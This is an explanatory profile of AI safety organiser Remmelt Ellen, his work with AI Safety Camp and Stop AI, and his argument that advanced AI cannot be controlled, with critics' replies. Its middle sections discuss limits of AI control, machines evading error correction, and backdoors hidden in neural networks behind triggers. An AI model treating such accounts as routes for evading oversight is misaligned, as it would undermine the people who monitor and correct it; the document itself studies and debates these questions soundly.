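# Remmelt Ellen's turn from AI safety field-building to backing Stop AI

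## Who is Remmelt Ellen, and how did his work change?

Remmelt Ellen is an organiser in AI safety, the field that works to prevent serious harm from AI systems. In 2018 he helped launch AI Safety Camp, a part-time training programme for newcomers. Since about 2022 he has argued that nobody can keep artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. AGI usually means AI that matches people across most tasks, but Ellen uses the term for machinery that learns and can maintain and reproduce its own parts without people. In 2024 he became an organiser of Stop AI, a protest group that has blocked the doors of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He later became an adviser to the group. He has continued to help run AI Safety Camp, although it trains people for research he mostly thinks is a dead end.

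### Effective altruism and the camp

Ellen came to AI safety through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. He began building up the movement in 2015 and co-founded Effective Altruism Netherlands. This was field-building, which means bringing in people, money and organisations rather than doing the research. He posts online as Remmelt. In *Consider paying me (or another entrepreneur) to create services for effective altruism* (2020), he called himself a non-profit entrepreneur within the movement. By then, grantmakers had made six grants to services he ran, and six fellow effective altruists had given him money towards his rent.

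The camp came out of the same work. In his *Proposal for the AI Safety Research Camp* (2018), Remmelt wrote that too few experts had time to train the people who wanted to enter the field. The organisers therefore planned to start newcomers straight away on concrete problems, with the aim of publishing papers. They scheduled the first camp for 12 to 22 April 2018 on Gran Canaria.

The camp now runs online for about three months. Someone with a research question proposes a project, the organisers help narrow it down, and the project's leader picks a team from the applicants. According to *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp*, leaders must give the camp at least ten hours a week. The organisers also say there that they want future AIs to be "either reasonably safe or not built at all". For the tenth edition, in early 2025, they received 405 applications for 32 projects. Ellen put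 the cost of that edition at $189,000, of which $110,000 paid three organisers and $76,000 went on stipends.

The organisers of AI Safety Camp accept every project that meets a minimum standard, so projects do not compete for places. Linda Linsefors, who organised the camp with Ellen for years, explained this in a comment about him on the fundraising page *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*. A project needs a plausible account of how it would help, and the organisers are strictest about rejecting work that could do harm. This policy left room for campaigns against AI development alongside research on making AI safe.

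On the same page, Ellen counted 43 AI safety jobs that alumni had taken and ten organisations they had founded. Projects that began at the camp had received $1.4 million in grants. The employers range from small research groups to the companies that build the most capable models, with one job at OpenAI, one job and two internships at DeepMind, and one contract at Anthropic. Two alumni took jobs at PauseAI, a campaign group, and one co-founded Stop AI.

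The organisers compiled these figures themselves to raise money, and some of these people would have entered the field anyway. A few alumni addressed that point. Lucius Bushnaq, who went on to Apollo Research, thought that without the camp, getting a job in AI safety would likely have taken at least a year longer and plausibly would never have happened. Oddly for a fundraising appeal, the organisers criticise jobs at the best-known employers on the list, calling positions at OpenAI "net negative" and saying they are seriously concerned about jobs at its rivals. When a prospective donor asked why others were holding back, Ellen cited the alumni at OpenAI and DeepMind as a reason not to give.

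### The forums and the protest groups

Ellen made his case mainly on two websites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. LessWrong is a discussion site about reasoning and the risks of AI, and it hosts much of the field's informal debate. The Effective Altruism Forum serves a similar purpose for the effective altruism movement. Readers of both sites vote on posts and comments, and the resulting score is called karma.

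PauseAI is the older and larger of the two protest groups. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023 (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*, Fortune). Its name comes from a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a pause. The group wants a temporary halt to the training of the most powerful general AI systems. Holly Elmore leads a separate American organisation, PauseAI US.

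Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who founded Stop AI in 2024, had both been involved in PauseAI. Kirchner was also organising protests under the name "No AGI", and on 12 February 2024 PauseAI US joined him for a lawful demonstration outside OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. According to a PauseAI US statement that circulated with WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, the two men wanted to take illegal direct action, such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors, and the leadership would not allow it. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. PauseAI US has its volunteers sign an agreement to obey the law, and at protests it assigns one of them to check that nobody obstructs the pavement.

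That is PauseAI's account, but Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* also presents Stop AI as the more radical group, best known for civil disobedience. The groups' aims also differ, with Stop AI seeking a permanent global ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Both founders are no longer with Stop AI, which says it removed them in 2025.

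In *Remmelt's Quick takes* (Remmelt, 2024), Ellen recommended donations to both groups in the split, along with a legal non-profit, a podcast on AI risk and organisations that lobby for artists.

### The order of events

Ellen's posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the name Remmelt, give most of the dates.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 March 2021 | Ellen posts a critique of "blindspots" in effective altruism and the rationality community around LessWrong. |
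| 19 December 2022 | He argues that mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour, cannot contribute to long-term AGI safety. |
| 2 June 2023 | He argues in *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?* that the problem of controlling AGI has no solution. |
| 7 February 2024 | He argues that technical safety research at AGI companies does more harm than good. |
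| 22 August 2024 | He calls for projects to stop harmful AI. |
| 14 October 2024 | He explains Stop AI's blockade of OpenAI to forum readers. |
| 5 December 2025 | He writes about Stop AI as an adviser to the group, after it expels Kirchner. |

Remmelt wanted to stop AI almost from the beginning, although the table suggests a slow drift from theory into protest. On 24 December 2022, five days after the interpretability post, he published a list of reasons why stopping the development of AGI is "hard but doable". His methods changed over the next two years. He first tried to persuade other people in the field. In 2023 he sought money on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects, to help bring lawsuits against AI companies, and told a sceptical reader there that suing companies was "business as usual". By October 2024, when *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* appeared, he was backing people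 who broke the law.

### Why he left effective altruism

Remmelt says on his forum profile that he is no longer part of effective altruism because of "overreaches" he saw there. In his view, leading figures ran technocratic projects that could go ruinously wrong, and the philosophy put more emphasis on influencing consequences than on letting people choose together. He also describes a culture in which people were eager to convert others but did not listen closely enough to take in their perspectives.

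Ellen believes that AGI is uncontrollable, and he also objects to a small group deciding how to bring it about. These views are independent, since a person could think AGI controllable and still object to a small group deciding, or could share his pessimism about control and stay in the movement. His comments on the lawsuit proposal reflect both views. He wrote that he had reached his limit after more than a hundred conversations in which people heard his concerns and then carried on as before. He thought this was because people who had built careers on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, would not easily change course, and because most of their funding came from people in technology. He concluded that there was "little point" in explaining to them why the work would fail.

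Careers and funding may well have made people slow to listen, but Ellen's explanation leaves out the simpler possibility that some of them understood the argument and did not find it convincing.

### The August 2024 post

Ellen gave his most direct account of the change in a short post of 22 August 2024, written to attract project proposals for the camp. He began by saying that the camp had supported many projects seeking technical solutions and that his two colleagues still supported such projects, then gave his own view in the rest of the post.

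Ellen defines safety as constraining a system's potential for harm. He argues that safety depends on context because harm comes from the way a system interacts with a world more complex than itself. In his view, nobody can establish that a model is safe by examining the model alone. He also argues that safety must be comprehensive, with engineers' duty to protect extending from a product's users to society and the ecosystem. If a company cannot design an AI product that avoids harming its current users, he sees no sound basis for believing that a much larger version will avoid harming future generations.

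He then turns to the companies and describes "a losing game". They scale up their models recklessly, he writes, and use researchers to give the public an impression of safety. The researchers lag behind, trying to contain models that are already in use and keep growing more complex and more connected to the outside world. Wealthy sympathisers, he says, have even helped companies to start up "safely".

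Ellen argues next that sincere people set out to solve the lethal risks and found deeper problems, which they could solve only in part and only on fragile assumptions that other researchers then questioned. He says that no one has found a way to control machinery once it begins to scale itself up, and that some researchers are finding sharp limits to control. He concludes that the field should tell the public that it did its best and that the problem is intractable. He sees dignity in that admission. He also thinks it frees safety researchers from having to clean up every risk that a chief executive creates, and that their duty is now to refuse to let the companies continue. He proposes an alliance with others who already resist, including artists, privacy advocates, workers, whistleblowers, consumer organisations and people who live near data centres.

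The post contains two arguments with different implications. If researchers are losing only because the companies move too fast, slowing the companies down would give the research a chance. If the problem has no solution, extra time doesn't help, and the only safe course is never to build the machinery. Ellen believes the second, stronger claim but doesn't prove it in the post; he refers readers to his longer writing on the limits of control. The "we" in his draft public statement also includes many researchers who don't think the problem is intractable. His step from today's harms to future ones is also weaker than he makes it sound, because one company's careless product doesn't show that a careful company would fail.

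Ellen ends with the kinds of project he wanted:

- research into neglected reasons for restricting AI, including a formal model of why AGI would be uncontainable
- engineering work that demonstrates how existing models are already unsafe, or that defines the limited conditions in which a model could be safe
- outreach to particular groups with a stake in the matter, such as a campaign to send messages to members of the US Congress
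- "direct action" that exposes the mass violation of a civil right and offers legal means of restricting the companies

Ellen gave a policy paper as his example of direct action. Less than two months later, he explained to the same readers why activists were barricading OpenAI.

### A change inside the camp

Before Ellen took up Stop AI, AI Safety Camp was already hosting the kind of work he was turning to. For its ninth edition, in early 2024, the camp opened applications for 29 projects, four of which aimed to restrict corporate AI development. The organisers said they were the first to host a special area for such work and could, with funding, raise the number to 15 the next year. But Ellen counted only about five of the tenth edition's 32 projects as Stop/Pause, the camp's name for work to slow or stop AI development.

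*AI Safety Camp 10*, the call for team members, lists those five projects. Two would help PauseAI, one with recruiting members and the other with lobbying and public communication. Another would build a course on the gaps AI exposes in existing law. The remaining two, a paper on a global pause in large training runs and a video campaign for Stop AI, still needed leaders. Ellen offered a separate project with the researcher Anders Sandberg to formalize mathematically the argument that AGI is uncontainable. Most of the other projects were technical, and several were in mechanistic interpretability, research Ellen had dismissed two years before.

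His colleagues did not go as far as he did. Robert Kralisch coordinated the conceptual and technical research. Linsefors was in favour of all the Stop/Pause projects and had suggested listing them first on the camp's website, because she did not think researchers would solve alignment in time. She agreed with Ellen that much of the field was far too friendly with the leading AI companies, but she thought technical alignment was worth working on as well as trying to slow AI down. When she stepped back from organising, she said she was tired of running the same event and that nothing was wrong with the camp.

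Ellen's share of the programme then grew. In a later appeal, written after ten editions, AI Safety Camp reported that Stop/Pause projects had doubled to 10 for the next edition, while Kralisch had accepted 19 research projects. Stop/Pause projects therefore made up about a third of the total, up from roughly a sixth. In its 2026 fundraiser for the twelfth edition, AI Safety Camp said it was looking into starting more projects in neglected areas, "particularly for slowing down AI development", and named Ellen as the contact for them. In late November 2026, Ellen still described himself on Manifund as the camp's Stop/Pause coordinator, running the programme with Kralisch.

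## Why does he think advanced AI cannot be kept safe?

Ellen set out his case on 2 June 2023 in *The Control Problem*. He credits all the technical reasoning to his mentor Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher, and says he probed Landry's argument for a year and a half before accepting it. He compares safe AGI to the perpetual motion machine, which inventors pursued for centuries although the laws of physics rule it out. Ellen wanted researchers to find out whether safe AGI is possible before anyone tries to build it. He wrote that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had bet tens of millions of dollars on a solution existing, and that it might be prudent to spend a few million on the possibility that none does.

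### What he means by AGI, safety and control

Ellen defines AGI as machinery that can maintain and reproduce itself, which fits an economy better than a chatbot. He writes that a corporation would count as general AI if it automated its whole chain of production, including the upkeep of its machines. He placed GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in a fuzzy gap between narrow and general AI.

In *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* (2025), his fullest recent account, Ellen calls this machinery "fully autonomous AI" and says he does not expect it in the next few years. He also mentions Igor Krawczuk's argument that companies may never build it, because the supply chains would cost too much and human workers are so adaptable. Ellen's argument does not cover an AI system that still relies on people for chips and electricity, however capable it is. Someone could therefore accept the argument and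 conclude only that people should keep control of the factories. Ellen thinks companies will give up that control because machines are cheaper than workers.

He uses "stays safe" to mean that the chance of AGI eventually killing everyone has a guaranteed ceiling. The ceiling could be any reasonable percentage, not necessarily zero, but it has to hold over the long term. In 2023 he put the long term at decades to centuries, and in 2025 at about 500 years.

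Ellen describes control as a feedback loop in which a machine measures what is happening, compares it with what should be happening, and acts to close the gap. He argues that alignment also needs such a loop, because even a machine with good goals has to keep checking whether its actions have the intended effects. He divides the loop into five steps and suggests limits at each.

| Step | What the machine has to do | Limits Ellen suggests |
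|---|---|---|
| Detect | Take in signals from its surroundings and its own hardware | Sensors are local, noise hides faint signals, and storage loses detail. |
| Model | Build a picture of the world from those signals | The world is more complex than the machine, which also cannot know what code it will learn from future inputs. |
| Simulate | Work out how its effects will spread | Tiny differences can grow into large ones, and some processes have no shortcut, so the only way to learn the result is to run them. |
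| Compare | Check those effects against values that stand for human safety | The machine has to weigh very different effects on a common scale and choose between conflicting values. |
| Correct | Act to bring harmful effects back into line | Processing takes time, and local actuators such as motors cannot reach effects that have spread widely. |

Ellen argues that these losses multiply from step to step. But in the post he presents most of the limits as questions for academics, and he omits the formal reasoning for brevity. All control is incomplete in these ways. A thermostat can't track the air molecules in a room, yet it keeps the room warm. Ellen accepts that control need not be complete, and asks whether the amount possible exceeds the amount necessary. He thinks AGI needs far more control than an ordinary product, because the machinery would have to catch every kind of effect that could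 end human life. He doesn't measure either amount, so the post doesn't answer his question.

He had already used this reasoning against mechanistic interpretability in December 2022. He argued that what matters is how a network's parts interact with the outside world, and that nobody can determine this by examining the parts alone. He later added, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *The Control Problem*, that if researchers remove every harmful component they can detect, the ones they miss are left to grow.

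Commenters thought the interpretability post claimed far too much. One compared it to dismissing antibiotics because many infections aren't bacterial. Another pointed out that at least six of his specific arguments would apply to any computer program with inputs and outputs, yet people can learn useful things about programs by studying them. That is a good answer to the claim that interpretability cannot contribute to long-term safety. Ellen's reasoning better supports the more modest claim that interpretability won't be enough by itself.

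### Uncontainability and substrate-needs convergence

Ellen draws two conclusions, one much stronger than the other. The first, uncontainability, is that no method can guarantee that AGI's long-term risk of killing everyone stays below an acceptable limit. He considers this reason enough never to build AGI, on the precautionary principle. Even if this conclusion is true, the actual risk could still be low, because uncontainability is only about what people can guarantee.

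His stronger claim is that the risk rises towards certainty and nothing can change the trend. He bases this claim on substrate-needs convergence. A substrate is the physical material something is made of, and its "needs" are the conditions under which that material can form and last.

Ellen's argument starts with the fact that hardware breaks down. A self-sufficient machine therefore has to make new parts, which means maintaining mines, refineries, chip plants and power stations. The parts and the code stored in them vary. Some variants happen to affect their surroundings in ways that help them last or get copied, and those variants become more common. Over time, Ellen argues, the population of parts reshapes the environment in ways that favor its own survival and copying, whatever goals the designers gave the machine.

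AI safety researchers more often discuss instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal will seek resources because they help it reach that goal. Substrate-needs convergence doesn't depend on an AI planning anything. When a commenter described the machines as having an "incentive" to ruin the Earth, Ellen objected that small dinosaurs had no incentive to turn hair-like growths into feathers either.

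Ellen uses temperature to illustrate his claim that an environment suited to machines would kill people. Manufacturers have to heat silicon above 1,400 °C to melt it for chips, and computers run best in extreme cold, while people need roughly room temperature throughout their lives. The example doesn't show that these different needs conflict, since people already work near the furnaces that melt silicon. Ellen himself says temperature is misleading because engineers can measure it and control it locally. He is more concerned about the innumerable other conditions that the machinery would need and that no control system could track. He therefore gives no worked example of the most important step in his argument, from machines having different needs to those needs killing people.

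A commenter named Mitchell suggested that the machines could use the rest of the solar system, or live in symbiosis with people. Ellen replied that a population of parts has no way to decide collectively to leave, and that those that stayed would be enough to kill everyone. He thought people would have nothing to trade in a symbiosis, because the machines would be better at physical work, intellectual work and reproducing themselves.

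Landry estimates that the process would take less than 500 years. Evolution took billions of years to produce people, but Ellen argues that machines would change faster. They would start with abilities copied from people, spread code in milliseconds and replace hardware within weeks. They would also make bigger changes to the Earth, because its present state is far from what suits them.

In *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* he adds a calculation that if technology's energy use keeps growing exponentially as it has for the past thousand years, waste heat will make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in under 400 years. This is a poor argument for his timescale, because the same growth would have the same result without AGI, and energy use would have to stop growing long before lead melted. He says that he cannot calculate the actual rate for autonomous AI, and that Landry and the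 researcher Anders Sandberg meant to discuss Landry's reasoning at a workshop but got distracted.

### From repeated failures to 99%

In an October 2024 press release, Stop AI put the chance that AGI would cause human extinction above 99%. Ellen called the release's reasoning a leap and gave a longer argument for the same figure. He wrote that nobody can test AGI's safety in advance, because AGI doesn't exist yet, and nobody can model everything it would do to the world. Engineers know that complex systems eventually fail in unexpected ways, he argued, and if AGI lasts long enough, repeated failures will push the risk past 99%. He then used the limits to control and substrate-needs convergence to explain why the machinery could not prevent those failures.

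Repeated risks add up to near certainty only under some conditions. Write p₁ for the chance of extinction in the first year, p₂ for the chance in the second year if people survive the first, and so on. The total risk after n years is then

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The following numbers are purely illustrative, and nobody has estimated the real ones.

| Yearly risk | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Constant at 0.1% | About 39% after 500 years, and above 99% after about 4,600 years |
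| Constant at 0.92% | About 99% after 500 years |
| 0.1% in the first year, then halving every year | Never more than about 0.2% |

In the last case, people almost certainly survive even though failure remains possible every year, forever. To reach a 99% chance of extinction, Ellen has to show that error correction cannot keep lowering the risk fast enough. To reach it within the 500 years he gives, he also has to show that the yearly risk averages nearly 1%, but he writes only that failures build up "at some unknown rate".

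A reader of his Stop AI post raised much the same objection. The reader said that a capable AI would look for ways to make its own failure less likely, and could split into several independent agents so that the rest could stop any one that went wrong. Ellen answered that a machine can't correct effects it can't track, and that adding parts creates many more ways for them to interact. When the reader compared the arrangement to a democracy, Ellen replied that a democracy consists of people with similar needs. So Ellen would reject the halving case because of the limits to control, but he has yet to show that those limits are tight enough.

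### Could the machines correct their own errors?

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, told Ellen that semiconductor factories are full of automated systems, yet their failures don't build up and kill everyone inside, because people and machines notice errors and fix them. Ellen replied that factories are also safe because they depend on people. If a plant harms too many workers, the others leave, and the same goes for the builders, miners and suppliers it relies on. He said AGI would remove that dependence, leaving only deliberate control to protect people.

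This is one of Ellen's best points because it explains why the record of today's factories is weak evidence about machinery that runs without workers. But it shows only that people would have lost a second safeguard, not that deliberate control would fail.

Others trust better error correction to solve the problem. Engineers can store data with enough redundancy that random corruption almost never survives, and a commenter on *The Control Problem* argued that an aligned AI could use such codes to build a successor that stayed uncorrupted until the end of the universe. Ellen replies that error correction works for bits but gets harder at every level above them. A computer can restore a flipped bit by checking it against a copy, but it can't use a copy to tell whether the word "kill" in a program's output is an error, because that depends on the context. An attacker can also hide a harmful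 behaviour in a neural network that appears only after a particular trigger, and the developers may have no practical way to find it. For AGI, errors could arise anywhere in the mines, factories and data centres that keep it running.

Inspection can miss the hidden triggers, but somebody plants those on purpose. Ellen believes selection among the machine's own parts would hide harm in the same way, because harmful variants would spread only if they escaped correction. That could happen, but evidence about deliberate attacks can't show how often it would.

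He also argues that a controller would have to keep learning to keep up with the AI. The controller would then need a controller of its own, and so on without end. One commenter asked why the controller could not keep its goals fixed, protect them with redundancy, and learn new facts while it supervised other machines. Ellen passed the commenter's questions to Landry. The regress starts only if learning about the world must also change the controller's goals, which Ellen hasn't shown.

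Lucius Bushnaq, the camp alumnus, thought a superintelligence would be powerful enough to control for evolution among its parts. Ellen replied that more intelligence requires more components, and that the ways those components can affect one another and the world multiply faster than the machine's ability to track them. Bushnaq found Landry's arguments entirely unconvincing and eventually gave up explaining why. Ellen's comparison counts every possible effect, but a controller needs to deal only with the dangerous ones. Engineers often rule out whole classes of failure by design, as error-correcting codes do, without predicting each failure.

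Kwa raised a different possibility, that harmless AIs could spread more successfully than harmful ones. If so, Kwa said, nobody can be 99% confident of extinction. Kwa was drawing on the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that natural selection would favour selfish AIs, but that people could counter the pressure by designing the AIs' motivations carefully, constraining what they can do and building institutions that reward cooperation.

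Ellen thinks Hendrycks's account leaves out the physical side. In *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?*, a short September 2025 version of his argument, he says that even a single AI consists of many parts spread across its infrastructure, and that selection would act on those parts even without competition between AIs. He compares human safety measures to a faulty immune system that kills helpful gut bacteria. Selection would remove these measures because they would hold back the machinery's growth. But this assumes that safety always puts a part at a disadvantage. If the factories copied only parts that passed a safety check, passing it would be an advantage. Ellen would say that harmful parts would learn to pass, so the dispute depends on how good the checks can be.

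Mitchell's main objection was that human societies sometimes resist tempting options for generations. He pointed out that most Hindus in India have long refused to eat cows, although the meat would be useful. He suggested that an AI civilisation might show similar restraint, with many redundant safeguards that would all have to fail at once. Ellen replied that people and cows need nearly the same environment, that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, and that among machines the restraint would have to be almost universal. He added that redundancy works in aircraft because engineers know what they are protecting and conditions stay fairly stable.

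He is right that one exception could matter more among machines that can multiply without limit. His point about age is weaker, since 4,000 years is eight times the period in which he expects extinction. He could reply that machines evolve faster, but he would then need to know the rate, which he hasn't calculated. Mitchell concluded that Ellen had described a plausible danger but not a logical necessity. Ellen agreed that restricting AI companies would also be justified if the problem were unsolvable only in practice. He also reported that another reader found the claim that evolution would overwhelm control "more asserted than proven".

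In *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control* (2025), Remmelt says his critics simplify both evolution and control, treating evolution as a slow search through random mutations and control as giving an AI the right goals. He thinks evolution happens through every physical interaction between the machine and its surroundings, while control can use only the signals that the machine's computers can process. He therefore thinks evolution has the wider reach, even if control is more sophisticated. Another commenter accepted that selection might eventually overcome control in a very large system, but expected the selection pressure to be so weak, and the AIs so good at correcting errors, that nobody would notice any effect before the Sun died.

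In October 2025 Ellen returned to perpetual motion and described safe AGI as a problem of "perpetual control". He reasoned that if only a tiny fraction of the ways a learning machine could change were safe, it would surely change in an unsafe way given enough time. That follows if the safe fraction is tiny and the machine moves among the possible changes more or less freely, but both assumptions are disputed. Physicists can rule out perpetual motion because they have well-tested laws about energy and entropy, but Ellen has no comparable law about control.

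### The hashiness model

Ellen and his collaborators have tried to formalize the argument. In late 2024, he and Sandberg offered a camp project called *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*. Landry had already written out his reasoning in computer programs and an analytical language of his own, but other researchers could not readily check it in that form. Over five conversations totaling eight hours, he and Sandberg reduced part of it to a simpler model.

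The term "hashiness" comes from cryptographic hash functions, which scramble an input so thoroughly that nobody can predict the output without running the whole calculation. A program that returns its input unchanged has no hashiness, and most programs fall somewhere in between. Sandberg proposed representing AGI as a function that turns strings of ones and zeros into other strings, and varying both its complexity and how much it mixes information. A second system would represent alignment and try to keep the outputs within a desired set. The mathematicians would then look for the point where no such system could succeed.

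Whether advanced AI can be kept safe depends partly on how its safe and lethal outputs are distributed. A simple rule could keep the machine to safe outputs if the two kinds fall in separate regions, but if they are thoroughly mixed, the controller might have to work through almost every case.

The project page acknowledges that nobody had proved uncontainability in mathematical notation from sound premises. It asks applicants to understand the model before looking for flaws, and admits that they will have to take the project's value partly on trust. Two grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on long-term risks, paid for the project. The team planned to draft at least one paper by April 2025. A successful proof would establish only uncontainability, and the page leaves the convergence on extinction for later work.

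Kwa read the proposal and predicted a result something like Rice's theorem, which says that no single method can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behaviour. Programmers can still verify particular programs, often by writing them to be easy to check. Kwa expected the new result to be only slightly relevant to AI because its premises would be too strong.

Ellen replied that the model would use conservative assumptions about how hashy AGI is and how hard it is to hit safe conditions. In *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* he answers the suggestion that engineers should build something more predictable, arguing that an AI held to predictable behaviour could not adapt well enough to the world to become fully autonomous. If so, every AGI would have to be at least somewhat hashy. But he qualifies the claim with "arguably", and a theorem would have to show that the amount of hashiness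 needed for autonomy is also enough to defeat control. The 2025 post explains the idea without the mathematics.

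## Why does he oppose safety research inside AI companies, and what does he propose instead?

If nobody can control AGI, safety research at the companies trying to build it is wasted effort, and Ellen thinks it is also harmful. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (Remmelt, 2024) gives four reasons why a safety researcher who joins OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic is likely to do harm.

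His first reason is the "losing game" he described again that August, in which safety researchers cannot catch up with the engineers scaling the models. Another is that techniques for inspecting or aligning a model also help engineers build a more useful product, and a warning about a dangerous ability can give someone the idea of building it. He also argues that competition changes the work staff are told to do, and that they can follow the new instructions or lose their jobs. DeepMind merged with Google Brain to do research with commercial uses, OpenAI partnered with Microsoft to release ChatGPT, and Anthropic told investors it would build a model ten times more capable. His last reason is safety-washing, the use of safety research to make a company or product look safer than it is. He says it helps companies recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and win customers.

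The evidence for this is uneven. The changes at the three companies were public knowledge, and the press had reported Anthropic's pitch from a leaked document in April 2023. But Ellen's only evidence that managers redirect safety staff was a rumour that Google was making DeepMind's safety researchers spend some of their hours on Gemini, its main AI model. He wrote that he could not confirm it, and later told a LessWrong reader that he had heard it through two intermediaries. He also argued that long hours among well-paid colleagues impair people's judgement about safety. His example was a researcher who offered to read Ellen's outline on control and never got back to him.

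### How safety research could make things worse

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who replied on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that two of the four reasons could not show harm. If researchers cannot catch up, or competition distracts them, their work may do little good, but that doesn't make it harmful. Ellen agreed that failing to catch up could only push the benefit towards zero. The case for harm therefore depends on the other two reasons, which are that safety work helps products and that it contributes to safety-washing. Ellen relied mainly on safety-washing in his reply.

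Ellen distinguishes actual safety from perceived safety. AI companies depend on investors, customers, regulators and their own staff, who could restrict a company if they thought its systems were unsafe. Safety researchers make a company look safer, both by fixing problems that users notice and by suggesting, through their presence, that the company will solve the bigger problems in time. Ellen thinks their work hardly improves the actual safety of a system meant for every purpose, because the general problem is intractable. In his view, the research mainly persuades outsiders to let the company keep scaling.

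Cotton-Barratt accepted that the conclusion followed but doubted the premise. He thought imperfect methods might work long enough to get important safety research out of AI systems. He also thought employees who monitor a model's abilities could alarm outsiders as well as reassure them. He doubted that investors and regulators could tell a good safety team from a mediocre one, so hiring better researchers would do little for the company's image.

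Ellen called this last point "a fair argument" and said he would think about it. The point is a serious problem for his argument because he is advising individuals. A company can advertise its safety team whether or not a particular candidate joins, so that person may add almost nothing to perceived safety and still do some good. Ellen's point about products is stronger, because a more skilled researcher improves the product. Joe Carlsmith, for example, left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025 to help design Claude's character. That kind of work could make a model both safer and easier to sell.

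A LessWrong commenter objected that if a careful person refuses one of these jobs, someone less careful will take it, making the company's culture slightly less careful. The commenter thought this might justify taking even jobs that make models more capable. Ellen replied that it was a mistake to consider each decision alone. If career advisers and effective altruist organisations all stopped recommending the companies, he argued, a whole community would realise that it had to restrict those companies. He would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" take the jobs. But this answer works only if many people act together, so it gives little guidance to someone who has an offer now and expects others to keep accepting.

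### The dispute with 80,000 Hours

Ellen had already tried to change the advice people were getting when he emailed staff at 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation in the effective altruism movement, in 2023. He objected to how its job board presented jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic. The board listed them under AI safety and described them as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems, though some of the jobs were in IT support, software engineering or product management. He complained that applicants got no warning about the companies' record, and guessed that more than half of the audience knew little about it. He asked for a response within two weeks and said he would go public if he didn't get one.

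80,000 Hours removed one of the listings he had flagged, a software engineering job on a team handling human data, because the job looked more focused on capabilities than it had in the original advertisement. Ellen thought little else had changed, and he published his complaint under the February 2024 post.

Benjamin Hilton replied for 80,000 Hours that it disagreed with Ellen about safety research at AI companies. It listed jobs at the companies because it thought working there could be the best career step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles". Hilton had written an article urging people to take enormous care before joining an organisation that might do great harm. Ellen objected that readers could go straight from the job board to an application without seeing the article.

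He was right about that. Five days later Conor Barnes, also of 80,000 Hours, explained that staff had added links to the article in June 2023 but accidentally removed them a few weeks before Ellen's post. They restored the links and took down a listing for a prompt engineer and librarian, a job Ellen had named in his email.

80,000 Hours seems to have become more selective since then. In September 2025 a LessWrong reader pointed out that the Anthropic jobs it listed all seemed at least vaguely related to safety or alignment, but thought some would help only by making Anthropic more powerful. Ellen accepted the correction but added that Anthropic could still move people hired for safety into work on capabilities or products.

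### Whistleblowing

Derek Shiller, another forum commenter, asked whether Ellen would prefer that nobody at these companies worked on safety. Ellen said he would welcome employees who narrowed the systems' intended uses, as engineers do with other dangerous machines. He did not want companies to hire people for nearly ceremonial roles.

Shiller thought that even a ceremonial role could be worth taking. People inside learn what the company is doing, and colleagues who eat lunch with a worried researcher every day may take the risks more seriously. Safety staff would also be in place if the company's politics changed, and they could blow the whistle if the company behaved recklessly.

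"This is the crux for me," Ellen replied. If some employees exposed engineering malpractice already happening, he would have some hope that safety researchers at the companies did more good than harm. He had in mind copying books and personal data without permission, exploiting data workers, inadequate testing and pollution. He didn't want them to wait for clear signs of extinction risk, because he thought that would be too late. This doesn't fit easily with his advice to stay away from jobs at these companies, since people who refuse the jobs never see anything they could report.

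Disclosures since then only partly support him. In October 2024 Remmelt shared a former OpenAI researcher's allegation that the company had violated copyright law on a massive scale. This was the kind of information he had asked for, but it came from someone who had already left. In 2026 an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, according to Cal Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within the next decade.

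Coxon's statement warned about the future but did not expose current malpractice. Hubinger's reply fits Ellen's complaint that safety staff can talk about extinction with their colleagues and still not resist the scaling. But both of the people who spoke out had more credibility because they had worked at the companies, which supports Shiller's view.

### The case against Anthropic's founders

Ellen returned to the effects of competition in September 2025, in a long post that called Anthropic's leading researchers "moderate accelerationists". Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI saying they wanted to put safety first. Ellen argued that they had repeatedly sped up AI development, both before and after they left, and had justified this with flawed arguments about safety. He told readers that the post was not a balanced analysis.

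Ellen's best evidence comes from Dario Amodei's years at OpenAI. Drawing on a book by the journalist Karen Hao, Ellen describes how Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, insisted on using all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once to train GPT-3, though some colleagues had argued for a more gradual approach. Amodei hoped that a lead over competitors would give OpenAI time to make the models safe before releasing them, but the company soon offered GPT-3 commercially. In January 2020, Amodei and several other future founders of Anthropic also published research on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, training data and computing power. Ellen thinks this drew competitors' attention to scaling.

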